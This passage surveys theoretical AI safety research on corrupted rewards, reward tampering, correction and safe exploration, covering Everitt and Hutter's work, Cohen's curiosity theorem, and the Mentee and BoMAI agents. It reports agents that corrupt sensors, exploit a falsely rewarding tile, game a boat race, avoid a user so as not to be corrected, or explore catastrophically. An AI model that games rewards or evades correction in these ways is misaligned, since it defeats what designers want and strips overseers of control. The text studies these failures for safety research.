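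The constraint removes the agent's incentive to corrupt its sensors but does not guarantee that the sensors are accurate. If the two games were equally likely, sensors that swapped 1 and −1 would satisfy the constraint and cause the agent to learn the wrong game. Everitt and Hutter say that these sensors satisfy it even with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. By their own definition, however, the sensors then violate it after a loss, because they report 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. Everitt and Hutter's main safeguard is the assumption that an agent corrupts its sensors only when it has a reason to.

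The designer must give the utility functions starting probabilities that agree with B wherever the sensors are accurate, but does not have to list the forbidden actions or read the agent's internal description of the world. If there are finitely many rewards and utility functions, a designer who knows a few states where the sensors are accurate can find these probabilities by solving linear equations.

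Everitt and Hutter tried this in a toy model with 20 states, seven reward levels and ten utility functions. Two well-chosen states were enough to recover the probabilities. An ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state whose sensors reported the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent's permitted actions led only to states with accurate sensors. The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. Everitt and Hutter left open the case of longer interactions and the question of whether Solomonoff-style priors over environments and utility functions would agree closely enough for the method to work.

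### When any reward might be wrong

A designer may not know which rewards are honest. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied this case and treated software bugs, faulty sensors and deliberate intervention as one problem. They left AIXI's general setting for a Markov decision process (MDP), which restores the Markov property that Hutter had dropped. It has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Their version, the corrupt reward MDP, has two reward functions:

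- The true reward Ṙ(s) measures what the designers want in state s.
- The observed reward R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)) is what the agent sees, where the corruption function C_s can change the true reward in a different way in each state.

For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that the sensor reads 1 whatever the true reward is. In 2016, an agent trained on a boat-racing game kept circling a lagoon to hit the same targets, and lost every race. Regret here is measured in true reward.

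If rewards can be corrupted in arbitrary ways, no agent can do well in every case. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.5 for baking cakes. Showering could truly be worth 1 and baking 0, or the reverse, with a different corruption function producing the same observations. As in the heaven and hell example, the robot can't tell the two worlds apart, so it misses at least half the maximum reward in one of them. The general proof pairs every environment with such a mirror image and shows that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

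Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier by assuming that at most q states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Even so, an ordinary reward maximizer can do almost as badly as possible, and so can a Bayesian agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward. After exploring, either agent settles on one state. For nearly any starting beliefs of the Bayesian agent, there is a world with the same observations in which that state has the lowest true reward and another has the highest, although only two states are corrupt. With ten states that might be corrupt, the regret in that world approaches 0.9 per step.

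This is a worst case, and the Bayesian agent may do well on average over the worlds it considers possible. Everitt and colleagues think the worst case matters because agents tend to prefer corrupt states, as in the boat race. Their result also shows that value reinforcement learning depends heavily on the designer knowing some uncorrupted states, because treating rewards as evidence is not enough without a way to check them.

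### Checking rewards from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so if a corrupt state gives a falsely high reward, the agent has no other evidence to correct it. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about one state while in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen might ask someone there whether showering is useful.

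Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. If reports from both states give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, the agent can believe them, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary agent sees only each state's own reward, so seeing 0 in the first state and 1 in the second leaves three of the four possible reward functions open.

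The theorem requires that the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q reports are wrong, so a majority vote gives the true reward. The agent can then learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time, and the Bayesian agent's average regret tends to 0. The bound on the learning time is extremely loose because it relies on a random walk. For a 5-by-5 grid with five actions, the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps.

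Everitt and colleagues conclude that careful human evaluations in a laboratory, or stories that an agent can hear in many places, could realistically meet these conditions. Watching what a person does in the agent's current state often could not meet them, because it reveals little about distant states. The designer has to supply either safe places to receive feedback or enough independent ones. The theorem fits faulty sensors best, since their errors depend on where the agent is. It doesn't help if the human evaluators share a mistaken view. Everitt and colleagues also leave open what happens when the agent's actions change the corruption function, for example if it builds a delusion box.

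### Choosing at random among good states

Without richer feedback, an agent can avoid relying on a single favorite state. Everitt and colleagues adapt quantilization, which Jessica Taylor had proposed in 2016 as an alternative to full maximization. Their agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Under the assumption that high rewards are common, at least a share 1 − δ of all states reach the threshold. A higher threshold means more reward from an honest state, but it also leaves fewer honest states among which a corrupt one can hide. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), where |S| is the number of states, and it limits average regret to

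1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret at most about 0.06 per step.

The paper also reports experiments with practical learning algorithms on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. Depending on the experiment, the grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard algorithm, set to act at random a tenth of the time, and softmax is a variant that favors actions with higher estimated value.

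| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning averaged an observed reward of about 0.92 because it spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent did much better on average, but its results varied widely between runs because a run could end on a goal tile or on the corrupt one.

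The regret bound does not apply to this grid, where most tiles have low rewards. Only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile meet any of the three thresholds, so choosing uniformly among them should give a true reward of about 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results with two and four goals are close to these values. With one goal, the results at the two higher thresholds are far lower than expected, and the paper does not discuss why.

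The designer has to choose the threshold, which requires some idea of how many states are corrupt. Good states also have to outnumber corrupt ones. Where an agent can't collect reward by staying still, a more general version chooses among policies instead of states. This version has to estimate the value of every fixed policy, and the authors say it is unsuitable for practical use.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

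In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguished corruption of the function that calculates the reward from corruption of the information that function receives. They looked for designs that give the agent no reason to cause either. A journal version followed in 2021.

Their method uses diagrams whose arrows run from cause to effect. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to the reward it maximizes. For an ordinary agent, such a chain runs through the future reward function, because changing the function changes later rewards. If Θ_t is the reward function in use at time t and S_t is the state, an ordinary agent planning at time k maximizes the expected sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future times t. The proposed agent instead maximizes the expected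 sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). It judges every future state by its current reward function, so a later change to the function does not directly increase the sum it maximizes.

Jürgen Schmidhuber had used this idea in 2007 for programs that rewrite themselves. Everitt's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, called it simulation optimization, and Everitt and colleagues later renamed it current-reward-function optimization. It has two versions, and in only one does the agent take into account that a changed reward function would change its later actions.

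In a small gridworld, the designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. The agent can alter the function by stepping on certain tiles. If it steps on the user's tile, the user corrects the function.

- An ordinary reward maximizer changes the function so that rocks and diamonds both earn reward, then collects both.
- A current-reward agent that foresees its changed behavior avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks.
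- A current-reward agent that ignores this effect takes its direct route past the user, receives the correction, and collects diamonds.

The agent that avoids the user is the realistic agent of 2016, and the one that accepts the correction uses the same rule as the ignorant agent. The ignorant agent's indifference had looked like a fault because it could lead to accidental damage, but here it lets people correct the agent. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They also cite work suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the reward function, while some variants of SARSA, another standard algorithm, may take them into account.

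The indifferent agent has no reason to seek a correction, so it would keep collecting rocks if the user stood out of its way. An agent that tries to learn the intended reward function directly would go to the user as soon as possible if it knew that the user's feedback was trustworthy. The designer of that agent has to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, including feedback that the agent has influenced. Alternatively, an agent can maximize the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy. This requires a suitable safe policy, and the agent must be able to predict what would have happened under it.

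The argument for the indifferent agent assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward function scores states of the world, not future versions of itself. The first assumption fails if, for example, others can read the reward function, because the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. For the version of the agent that foresees its changed behavior, the argument also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. The designer still has to supply a good reward function or a reliable way to correct a bad one.

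The current reward function does not protect against false input. In another gridworld, the reward function counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to the image, and the unchanged function then gives it full reward. Everitt and colleagues note that a reward function with access to the full history could reward only the correct sequence of actions, but a designer who knew that sequence could program it directly.

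They see more promise in Hibbard's proposal to reward the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its camera image. An agent that remembers taping on the pictures can still represent where the real diamonds are. The agent judges its plans with its current predictive model as well as its current reward function, which removes any incentive to distort these beliefs. The designer must supply a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. The remedy therefore requires people to interpret the agent's internal descriptions of the world, whereas the earlier proposal, value reinforcement learning, was meant for agents whose descriptions people can't read.

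## Why an agent that explores everything ends up destroyed or disabled

Even an agent with an accurate reward signal has to experiment to learn how its world works, and it can't undo every experiment. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) examined agents that are certain to eventually act as well as possible in any computable environment. They proved that if the true environment satisfies one assumption, such an agent will, with probability 1, be either "destroyed" or "incapacitated". A journal version followed in 2021.

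### Two forms of asymptotic optimality

Theorists call this kind of eventual success asymptotic optimality. Tor Lattimore and Hutter introduced two forms of it in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Both concern the difference in value between the best policy for the true environment and the agent's own policy, given the history so far.

- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap tends to 0 with probability 1 in every computable environment.
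- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far tends to 0 with probability 1 in every computable environment.

Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and another gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/3. An agent that presses the worse button only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on meets the weak standard here, because those steps make up a share of all steps that shrinks toward zero. It fails the strong standard because its expected reward falls short of the best available by the same amount at each of those steps.

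An agent can fall into a trap and still meet both standards, because they measure the gap from wherever the agent has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) acknowledge in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that even an agent that kills itself at the first step meets them. The 2020 theorem shows that pursuing even such a lenient goal is dangerous.

AIXI does not meet either standard. Hutter had conjectured that it met the weak one, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) adds that a Bayesian agent can fail even when its list of environments is finite and each has a positive weight. Cohen and his co-authors discuss three agents that succeed:

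- The Thompson sampling agent draws a world-model at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that model for a while, and then draws again. It is weakly optimal.
- BayesExp, also weakly optimal, explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and the threshold falls over time.
- Inq, the subject of the 2019 paper, explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. It is strongly optimal, provided it does not grow ever more farsighted.

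Simpler exploration methods fail in some computable environments. Suppose an agent acts at random with probability 1/t at step t, and a feature can be observed only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. On average, the agent acts at random at only one of those steps (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1), so it may never learn about the feature.

### The theorem and its assumption

The theorem applies to any event, including the agent's destruction. An event is accessible infinitely often if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which following some computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with probability above some fixed ε > 0. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible.

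Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of "destroyed" open. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. They call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability to become incapacitated, since even a pen gives a person the means to destroy themselves.

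The assumption, called No Heaven, requires that the agent's value in the true environment never approach the maximum of 1, though individual rewards of 1 may still occur infinitely often. Without this assumption, an agent already sure of near-perfect rewards forever would have nothing to gain by exploring. The three known agents don't need the assumption, because they explore enough to end up destroyed or disabled even if a heaven exists.

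Under Theorem 1, if the No Heaven assumption holds and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. Theorem 2 is nearly the same for weakly optimal agents, but it requires the recurring situation to take up a lasting share of all time steps.

### One untried lever

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.5 at every step by working. There is also a lever it has never pulled. In the true world, each pull gives no reward and has a 10% chance of destroying the agent.

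Consider world 1, which is identical except that the first pull brings a reward of 1 at that step and forever after. If the agent never pulls the lever, it sees the same things in both worlds. But in world 1 the best policy is then always worth 1 and the agent's policy only 0.5, so the difference never shrinks. World 1 is computable if the true world is, and the agent's guarantee covers it. The agent must therefore eventually pull the lever with probability 1.

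Suppose the agent pulls, survives and gets nothing. That rules out world 1, but not world 2, in which the second pull opens heaven. For every n there is a world n, in which the nth pull opens heaven, so the agent must try again however many times it has failed. It must do so even if it considers these worlds very unlikely, because the guarantee has to hold in all of them. The agent has a 35% chance of surviving 10 pulls and a 0.5% chance of surviving 50.

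The general proof replaces the lever with any plan that consists of following a computable policy for any number of steps m from a recognizable situation that keeps recurring. If the agent completed the plan only n − 1 times, it would fail in the world where the nth completion leads to heaven. An induction on m handles plans that take several steps. The agent must therefore carry out every such plan infinitely often, which Cohen and colleagues call the Try Everything Lemma. If one of these plans causes an event with probability at least ε each time, the chance of avoiding the event through N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which tends to 0 as N grows.

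The argument applies to more than the agent's own destruction. If the agent could repeatedly do something with a fixed chance of killing a bystander, the theorem would apply to the bystander's death too.

"Incapacitated" covers more than the word suggests. If the lever's 10% risk halved after every pull, the agent would probably survive forever. Destruction would count as inaccessible because no fixed ε lies below all the later risks, so the agent would count as incapacitated even though it had lost no ability. An agent that had made itself invulnerable would also count as incapacitated.

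A Bayesian agent can decide that the lever is not worth another try. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the second case. Each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Trying the uncertain action at the start, and giving up if it fails, is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability it assigns to the action never giving a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, although it prevents the agent from being asymptotically optimal.

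### Why ergodicity hides the danger

Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that from every state a suitable policy can reach every other state with probability 1. In an ergodic version of the lever world, someone would always repair the agent after an accident. The agent would lose some reward while it waited for repairs, and if the pulls became rare enough, the average loss would vanish. Trying everything would then be an excellent strategy, but it is fatal in a world without repairs, and no one could tell this from the agent's record in the ergodic world.

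Cohen and colleagues compare the ergodicity assumption with the common assumption that noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped). An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse when the real noise is different, but one designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically when the environment isn't ergodic, because the assumption rules out catastrophes.

The assumption can also be less obvious. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that many algorithms rely on someone resetting the agent at the start of each episode. They also criticize the usual goal of making average regret per step tend to 0, because it allows any number of serious mistakes as long as they become rare. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps has an error rate of 0.1%. If each mistake has a 1% chance of being fatal, the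 agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 23,000.

### Mentee

In a forum post about *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen summarized his attitude as "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He recommended having a person or another trusted entity explore instead. The paper's alternative agent, Mentee, maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs at most steps and lets a mentor choose the action at the others. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. BoMAI, posted a year earlier, also explored through a mentor, but Mentee plans beyond the current episode and needs a more intricate rule for when to defer.

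Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor tends to 0 (Theorem 3) and that, in the limit, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's (Theorem 4). Both results hold with probability 1, and neither requires the mentor to be an expert. The proofs assume that Mentee's lists of possible environments and mentor policies include the true ones, and that Mentee does not grow ever more farsighted.

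The proof of Theorem 3 relies on Mentee starting with finite uncertainty. If Mentee kept deferring to the mentor with more than some fixed probability, it would gain infinite information, which is impossible. In the proof of Theorem 4, Mentee's predictions become accurate for both its own policy and the mentor's. If the mentor's policy were better by some fixed amount, Mentee would eventually detect this and change its behavior.

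These theorems do not show that Mentee is safe. Theorem 4 compares it with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's present position, so if Mentee is in a trap, it need only do as well as a mentor would in the same trap. If the mentor never touches the lever, Mentee sees no evidence about pulling it and may wrongly conclude that pulling is its best action. Cohen and colleagues concede that this kind of poor generalization could destroy the agent as it pursues reward. The agent in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor do so there. Mentee can't use this rule because its full history never repeats.

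A mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this when the mentor can recognize danger in time, because it interferes less with the agent. But they think that in complex environments, a person may avoid some dangerous action sequences only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognize the danger if the agent began one.

### The gridworld experiment

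Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and was at least five moves from the start. Each cell had a 0.2 chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The other agents were Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. All the learners planned six steps ahead and began with equal probabilities for a cell being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap.

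Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than any of the three learners or its mentor. The three learners explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 6.7% of steps (plus or minus 2.5 percentage points), and this share declined slowly. Other random seeds gave similar results.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues ran the same three learners in grids without traps. Inq and BayesExp did equally well, and both beat Thompson sampling on a 20-by-20 grid because they kept seeking out unvisited cells. This habit killed them when the grid had traps. The later comparison favors Mentee, because its mentor knew where the traps were. It shows that the mechanism works when a mentor has such knowledge, but gives little evidence about mentors who are unsure what is dangerous.

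### How far the result reaches

Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no computable agent is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, so no program that anyone could run satisfies the theorem's conditions. The theorem also doesn't specify when an agent would be destroyed or disabled. An agent that had to succeed only in the lever worlds could meet the weak standard by pulling the lever at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Its chance of destruction would pass 50% by step 10 million but would not reach 90% until step 10²².

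One commenter on Cohen's post objected that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen replied that people are only pretty sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The commenter has a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, since the proof depends on contrived worlds, such as one where the 51st pull opens heaven. Cohen is right that an agent considering fewer possible worlds can still face the dilemma, as the two-world example of heaven and hell shows, but its destruction is no longer certain.

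Another commenter asked why the paper did not just recommend Bayesian agents. Cohen answered that almost every policy is optimal for some set of starting beliefs, so being Bayesian does not determine how much an agent explores. He saw a mentor as a kind of parent for a Bayesian agent. The paper also compares the mentor's role to that of parents, who let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck.

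The theorem does not cover a system that learns from recorded data or in simulation and then stops learning, because such a system does not explore the real world. If it crashes a simulated car, engineers can restart the program. Plaut and colleagues argue that this kind of training is not enough for general agents, because they will meet new situations after deployment and may behave unpredictably. That danger comes from poor generalization, which the theorem does not address.

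Their own agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. They assume that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, and they want the agent's total probability of catastrophe over all time to be close to the mentor's. An agent that asks less and less often cannot achieve this in general, even if the mentor never errs, but it can if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a world without catastrophes.

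*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this result to earning reward with no resets and infinitely many states. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same initial state, so falling into a trap counts as a failure, unlike in the Mentee result. The agent's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help both tend to 0, but slowly when situations differ in many ways. Over 100 million steps, ignoring constant factors, the bound on the share of steps spent asking is about 1% if situations vary along one dimension and 43% if they vary along ten. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which is much like detecting every unfamiliar input, an unsolved problem.

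## BoMAI: learning from a human mentor one episode at a time

An agent with a mentor needs a rule for when to ask for help. If it asks too seldom, it may miss things the mentor could have shown it, and if it never stops asking, it saves the mentor no work. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) gave BoMAI a rule based on how much it expects to learn. They proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor while asking the mentor less and less. The paper is the journal version of work they posted in 2019.

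BoMAI works in episodes of m steps. At each step it displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1, so the total reward for an episode is at most m. During some episodes a mentor, who is a different person from the operator, writes the text in BoMAI's place. The safety proof, but not the performance results, depends on BoMAI's sealed room and its prior against world-models that use a lot of memory.

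### One episode

Each episode runs as follows:

1. BoMAI finds the single world-model that it currently considers most probable.
2. It calculates how much it would expect to learn if the mentor took over for the episode. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to make the episode exploratory.
3. In an exploratory episode, the mentor chooses every action. In any other episode, BoMAI follows the policy that has the highest expected total reward for that episode in the chosen world-model.
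4. BoMAI updates its beliefs about the world. If the mentor acted, it also updates its beliefs about the mentor's policy.

AIXI averages over all its world-models, while BoMAI uses only the one with the highest weight, so the two can choose differently from the same evidence. Suppose model A has weight 0.4 and models B and C have 0.3 each. All three predict a reward of 0.9 for pressing the right button. For the left button, A predicts a reward of 1, while B and C predict 0. The weighted average is 0.4 for the left button and 0.9 for the right, so AIXI presses right. BoMAI uses only A's predictions, so it presses left.

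Planning with one model also removes AIXI's reason to experiment, which is that it might learn something it can still use. BoMAI plans as if it already knew which model was true, so it sees no value in experimenting and needs a separate rule to make it explore.

Cohen invited criticism of an early draft in a 2019 forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, where a commenter asked why BoMAI doesn't do the exploring itself. Cohen answered that under the cleverer exploration rules he had considered, an agent's curiosity would never be satisfied, and it would even have to test whether wiping out humanity brought a high reward. He also noted that the agent's performance eventually catches up with that of whatever policy does the exploring, which in BoMAI's case is a human's.

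### How much BoMAI expects to learn

BoMAI keeps a list of policies that the mentor might be following, each with a weight, alongside its list of world-models. The weight of a pair (ν, π) is the weight of world-model ν times the weight of mentor policy π. Watching the mentor for an episode would change these weights from w to some new values w′. The expected information gain is

IG = expected value of the sum over (ν, π) of w′(ν, π) × log(w′(ν, π) / w(ν, π))

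where the expectation runs over everything that BoMAI thinks might happen in the episode. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The exploration probability is

p_exp = the smaller of 1 and η × IG

where η is a positive constant that the designer chooses.

Suppose each episode is a single press of a button. BoMAI is certain what the right button does but has two equally likely models of the left one. In one model the left button always gives a reward, and in the other it never does. BoMAI also assigns equal probability to the mentor always pressing left and always pressing right. If the mentor presses left, BoMAI learns both the mentor's policy and the left button's effect, a gain of 2 bits. If the mentor presses right, it learns only the policy, a gain of 1 bit. The expected gain is 1.5 bits, so with η =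 0.1 BoMAI explores with probability 0.15.

Suppose BoMAI explores and the mentor presses right. BoMAI now expects to learn nothing more from the mentor, so its exploration probability drops to 0, although it still doesn't know what the left button does. The exploration probability depends only on what BoMAI expects the mentor's behavior to reveal.

### A finite bound on exploration

Theorem 1 limits the squares of the exploration probabilities, added up over all episodes:

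expected sum of p_exp² ≤ η × Ent(w) / (w(mentor) × w(μ))

Here w(mentor) and w(μ) are the starting weights of the mentor's actual policy and the true environment. Ent(w) is the entropy of the starting weights, the average of log(1/weight), which measures BoMAI's total uncertainty at the start.

The square comes from the exploration rule. If BoMAI explores with probability p, its expected gain from the episode is at least p × IG. Since p is at most η × IG, IG is at least p/η, so the expected gain is at least p²/η.

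BoMAI can't expect to gain more information than it lacks. The weight after one episode is the weight before the next, so the intermediate weights cancel when the gains are summed. This leaves log(final weight/starting weight) for each pair. No weight exceeds 1, so this is at most log(1/starting weight), and the average over all pairs is at most Ent(w). BoMAI therefore expects the squares to add up to at most η × Ent(w).

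BoMAI's calculation averages over every pair of mentor policy and environment it considers possible, and the true pair has weight w(mentor) × w(μ) in that average. In the worst case, all the exploration happens under the true pair, so the proof divides by this weight.

The argument fails if the starting entropy is infinite, which can happen even when the weights sum to 1. The Solomonoff weights have infinite entropy, so BoMAI needs a prior that falls off faster.

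With η = 1, an entropy of 10 and starting weights of 0.01 each, the bound is 10 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 100,000. Each episode with an exploration probability of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such episodes is at most ten million. If an episode lasts an hour, ten million episodes would take more than 1,100 years of continuous work. Under BoMAI's initial beliefs, the expected number is at most 1,000. The bound is 10,000 times larger because it allows for the truth being something BoMAI initially considered unlikely.

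Even these numbers are optimistic, because under a prior that halves the weight for every extra bit of description, a weight of 0.01 corresponds to a world-model of fewer than seven bits. If the true environment and the mentor's policy each took 1,000 bits to describe, with the other numbers unchanged, the bound would be about 10⁶⁰³. The agent might explore far less than this, but the proof doesn't establish a tighter bound. A designer can lower the bound by choosing a smaller η, but the agent then asks the mentor less often and learns more slowly.

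A finite sum of squares also allows infinitely many exploratory episodes. If the exploration probability were 1/i in episode i, the squares would sum to about 1.64, but BoMAI would call the mentor infinitely often, with about 14 calls expected in the first million episodes. The theorem does imply that the share of exploratory episodes tends to zero. In the example with a bound of 100,000, the expected share over the first N episodes is at most √(100,000/N), which is 10% after ten million episodes and 1% after a billion.

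### Predicting the mentor and itself

Theorems 2 and 3 compare the probability that BoMAI's most probable world-model assigns to each possible course of an episode with its probability in the true environment. With probability 1, the largest difference between the two tends to 0, both when the mentor chooses the actions (Theorem 2) and when BoMAI follows its own plan (Theorem 3).

Theorem 3 follows from a result Hutter proved in 2009. A predictor that always uses its most probable hypothesis eventually predicts correctly what it actually observes, if the true hypothesis started with positive weight. BoMAI follows its own plan in almost every late episode, so it keeps testing those predictions.

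Theorem 2 is harder to prove because BoMAI almost never sees the mentor act late in its life. The proof is by contradiction. If the most probable model's predictions about mentor-led episodes kept differing noticeably from the truth, watching such an episode would have a fair chance of shifting BoMAI's weights. The expected information gain would then stay above some positive level, and so would the exploration probability. But Theorem 1 implies that the exploration probability tends to 0, so the difference must vanish.

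This step requires that BoMAI's weight on the true pair never fall close to zero. The proof shows that 1 divided by this weight never rises in expectation, whatever has happened so far. A standard inequality then implies that the weight has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value, and at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth.

However, the link between exploration and accuracy is weak, so an agent that has almost stopped asking for help may still predict badly. Suppose the true pair holds at least a tenth of BoMAI's belief from some episode on, and η = 1. If the most probable model is then wrong by 10 percentage points about some course of events, the proof guarantees an exploration probability of only about one in 7.6 million. BoMAI doesn't know how much of its belief the true pair holds, so, as Cohen and colleagues point out, it can't work out from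 its expected information gain how large its prediction errors might be.

### Matching the mentor

For any positive margin, however small, with probability 1 BoMAI's expected reward in an episode eventually falls short of the mentor's by no more than that margin (Theorem 4).

The proof combines the two prediction theorems. Suppose the mentor would earn a reward of 7.00 in an episode, and BoMAI's model predicts the rewards of both the mentor's policy and BoMAI's own to within 0.05. The model's estimate for the mentor is then at least 6.95. BoMAI picks the policy with the highest estimate, so the estimate for its own policy is also at least 6.95, and its actual reward is at least 6.90. BoMAI's possible shortfall relative to the mentor shrinks as the prediction errors do.

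As with Mentee, the comparison starts from the situation the agent has already reached. If BoMAI's earlier answers have made the operator suspicious, the mentor in the comparison faces the same suspicious operator.

An agent could satisfy the theorem simply by handing every episode to the mentor, since it would then match the mentor from the first day. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the mentor is part of BoMAI, so building their general intelligence requires already having one. They answer with Theorem 1, because many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor if each asks for help less and less. The operators could also dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied, though they would lose any guarantee of further improvement. As a practical precedent, the paper cites the first expert-level programs for Go and StarCraft, which also learned with human guidance.

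### "Human-level intelligence"

Cohen and colleagues title Theorem 4 "Human-Level Intelligence" and argue that BoMAI could be called an artificial general intelligence because the result holds for any task. The theorem is weaker than its title suggests, since it compares BoMAI with one particular mentor and measures success by reward alone. If the mentor typed at random, BoMAI would be held only to the standard of random typing. Cohen and colleagues concede that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only insofar as the operator can recognize a correct answer. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered this the main weakness when he commented on the forum post. He thought people who relied on answers that merely look good would soon fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers.

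Cohen and colleagues also speculate that BoMAI would be "vastly superhuman", because no one comes close to learning everything they could from what they observe, whereas BoMAI draws the best available inferences and plans optimally on them. If an operator supplied enough data relevant to cancer, BoMAI would learn an accurate model of the disease and its treatments. It could then propose groundbreaking research even if the mentor was poor at the subject.

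None of the four theorems supports this. They guarantee accurate predictions for only two policies, the mentor's and BoMAI's own. Suppose the mentor always presses a button that gives a reward of 0.6, and a second button, which nobody has pressed, would give 1. If BoMAI's most probable model predicts a reward of 0.5 for the second button, BoMAI presses the first one forever. It would learn nothing new from watching the mentor, and its predictions about its own policy are perfect, so all four theorems hold while it receives 0.6 instead of 1. If the model had overestimated the second button's reward, BoMAI would have pressed it and discovered the error. BoMAI therefore tends to correct its overestimates, but its underestimates can last.

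The speculation therefore depends on BoMAI's prior leading it to models that also generalize to actions nobody has tried. This is plausible in the cancer example, where a simple theory that fits the data may well predict the effect of a new drug, but Cohen said in the forum discussion that he had not proved the claim.

Christiano also questioned the comparison with human ability because of the computation required. BoMAI searches through every sequence of actions, which he estimated would take 2ⁿ model evaluations for an episode of n steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 steps. He doubted that the result would be smarter than a group of 10³⁰ people, who could carry out the same search by hand and would probably find a better approach. Cohen replied that a practical version would replace the exhaustive search with a partial one, such as the tree search used in game-playing programs. He left open whether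 the safety properties would still hold.

### The truth must be on the list

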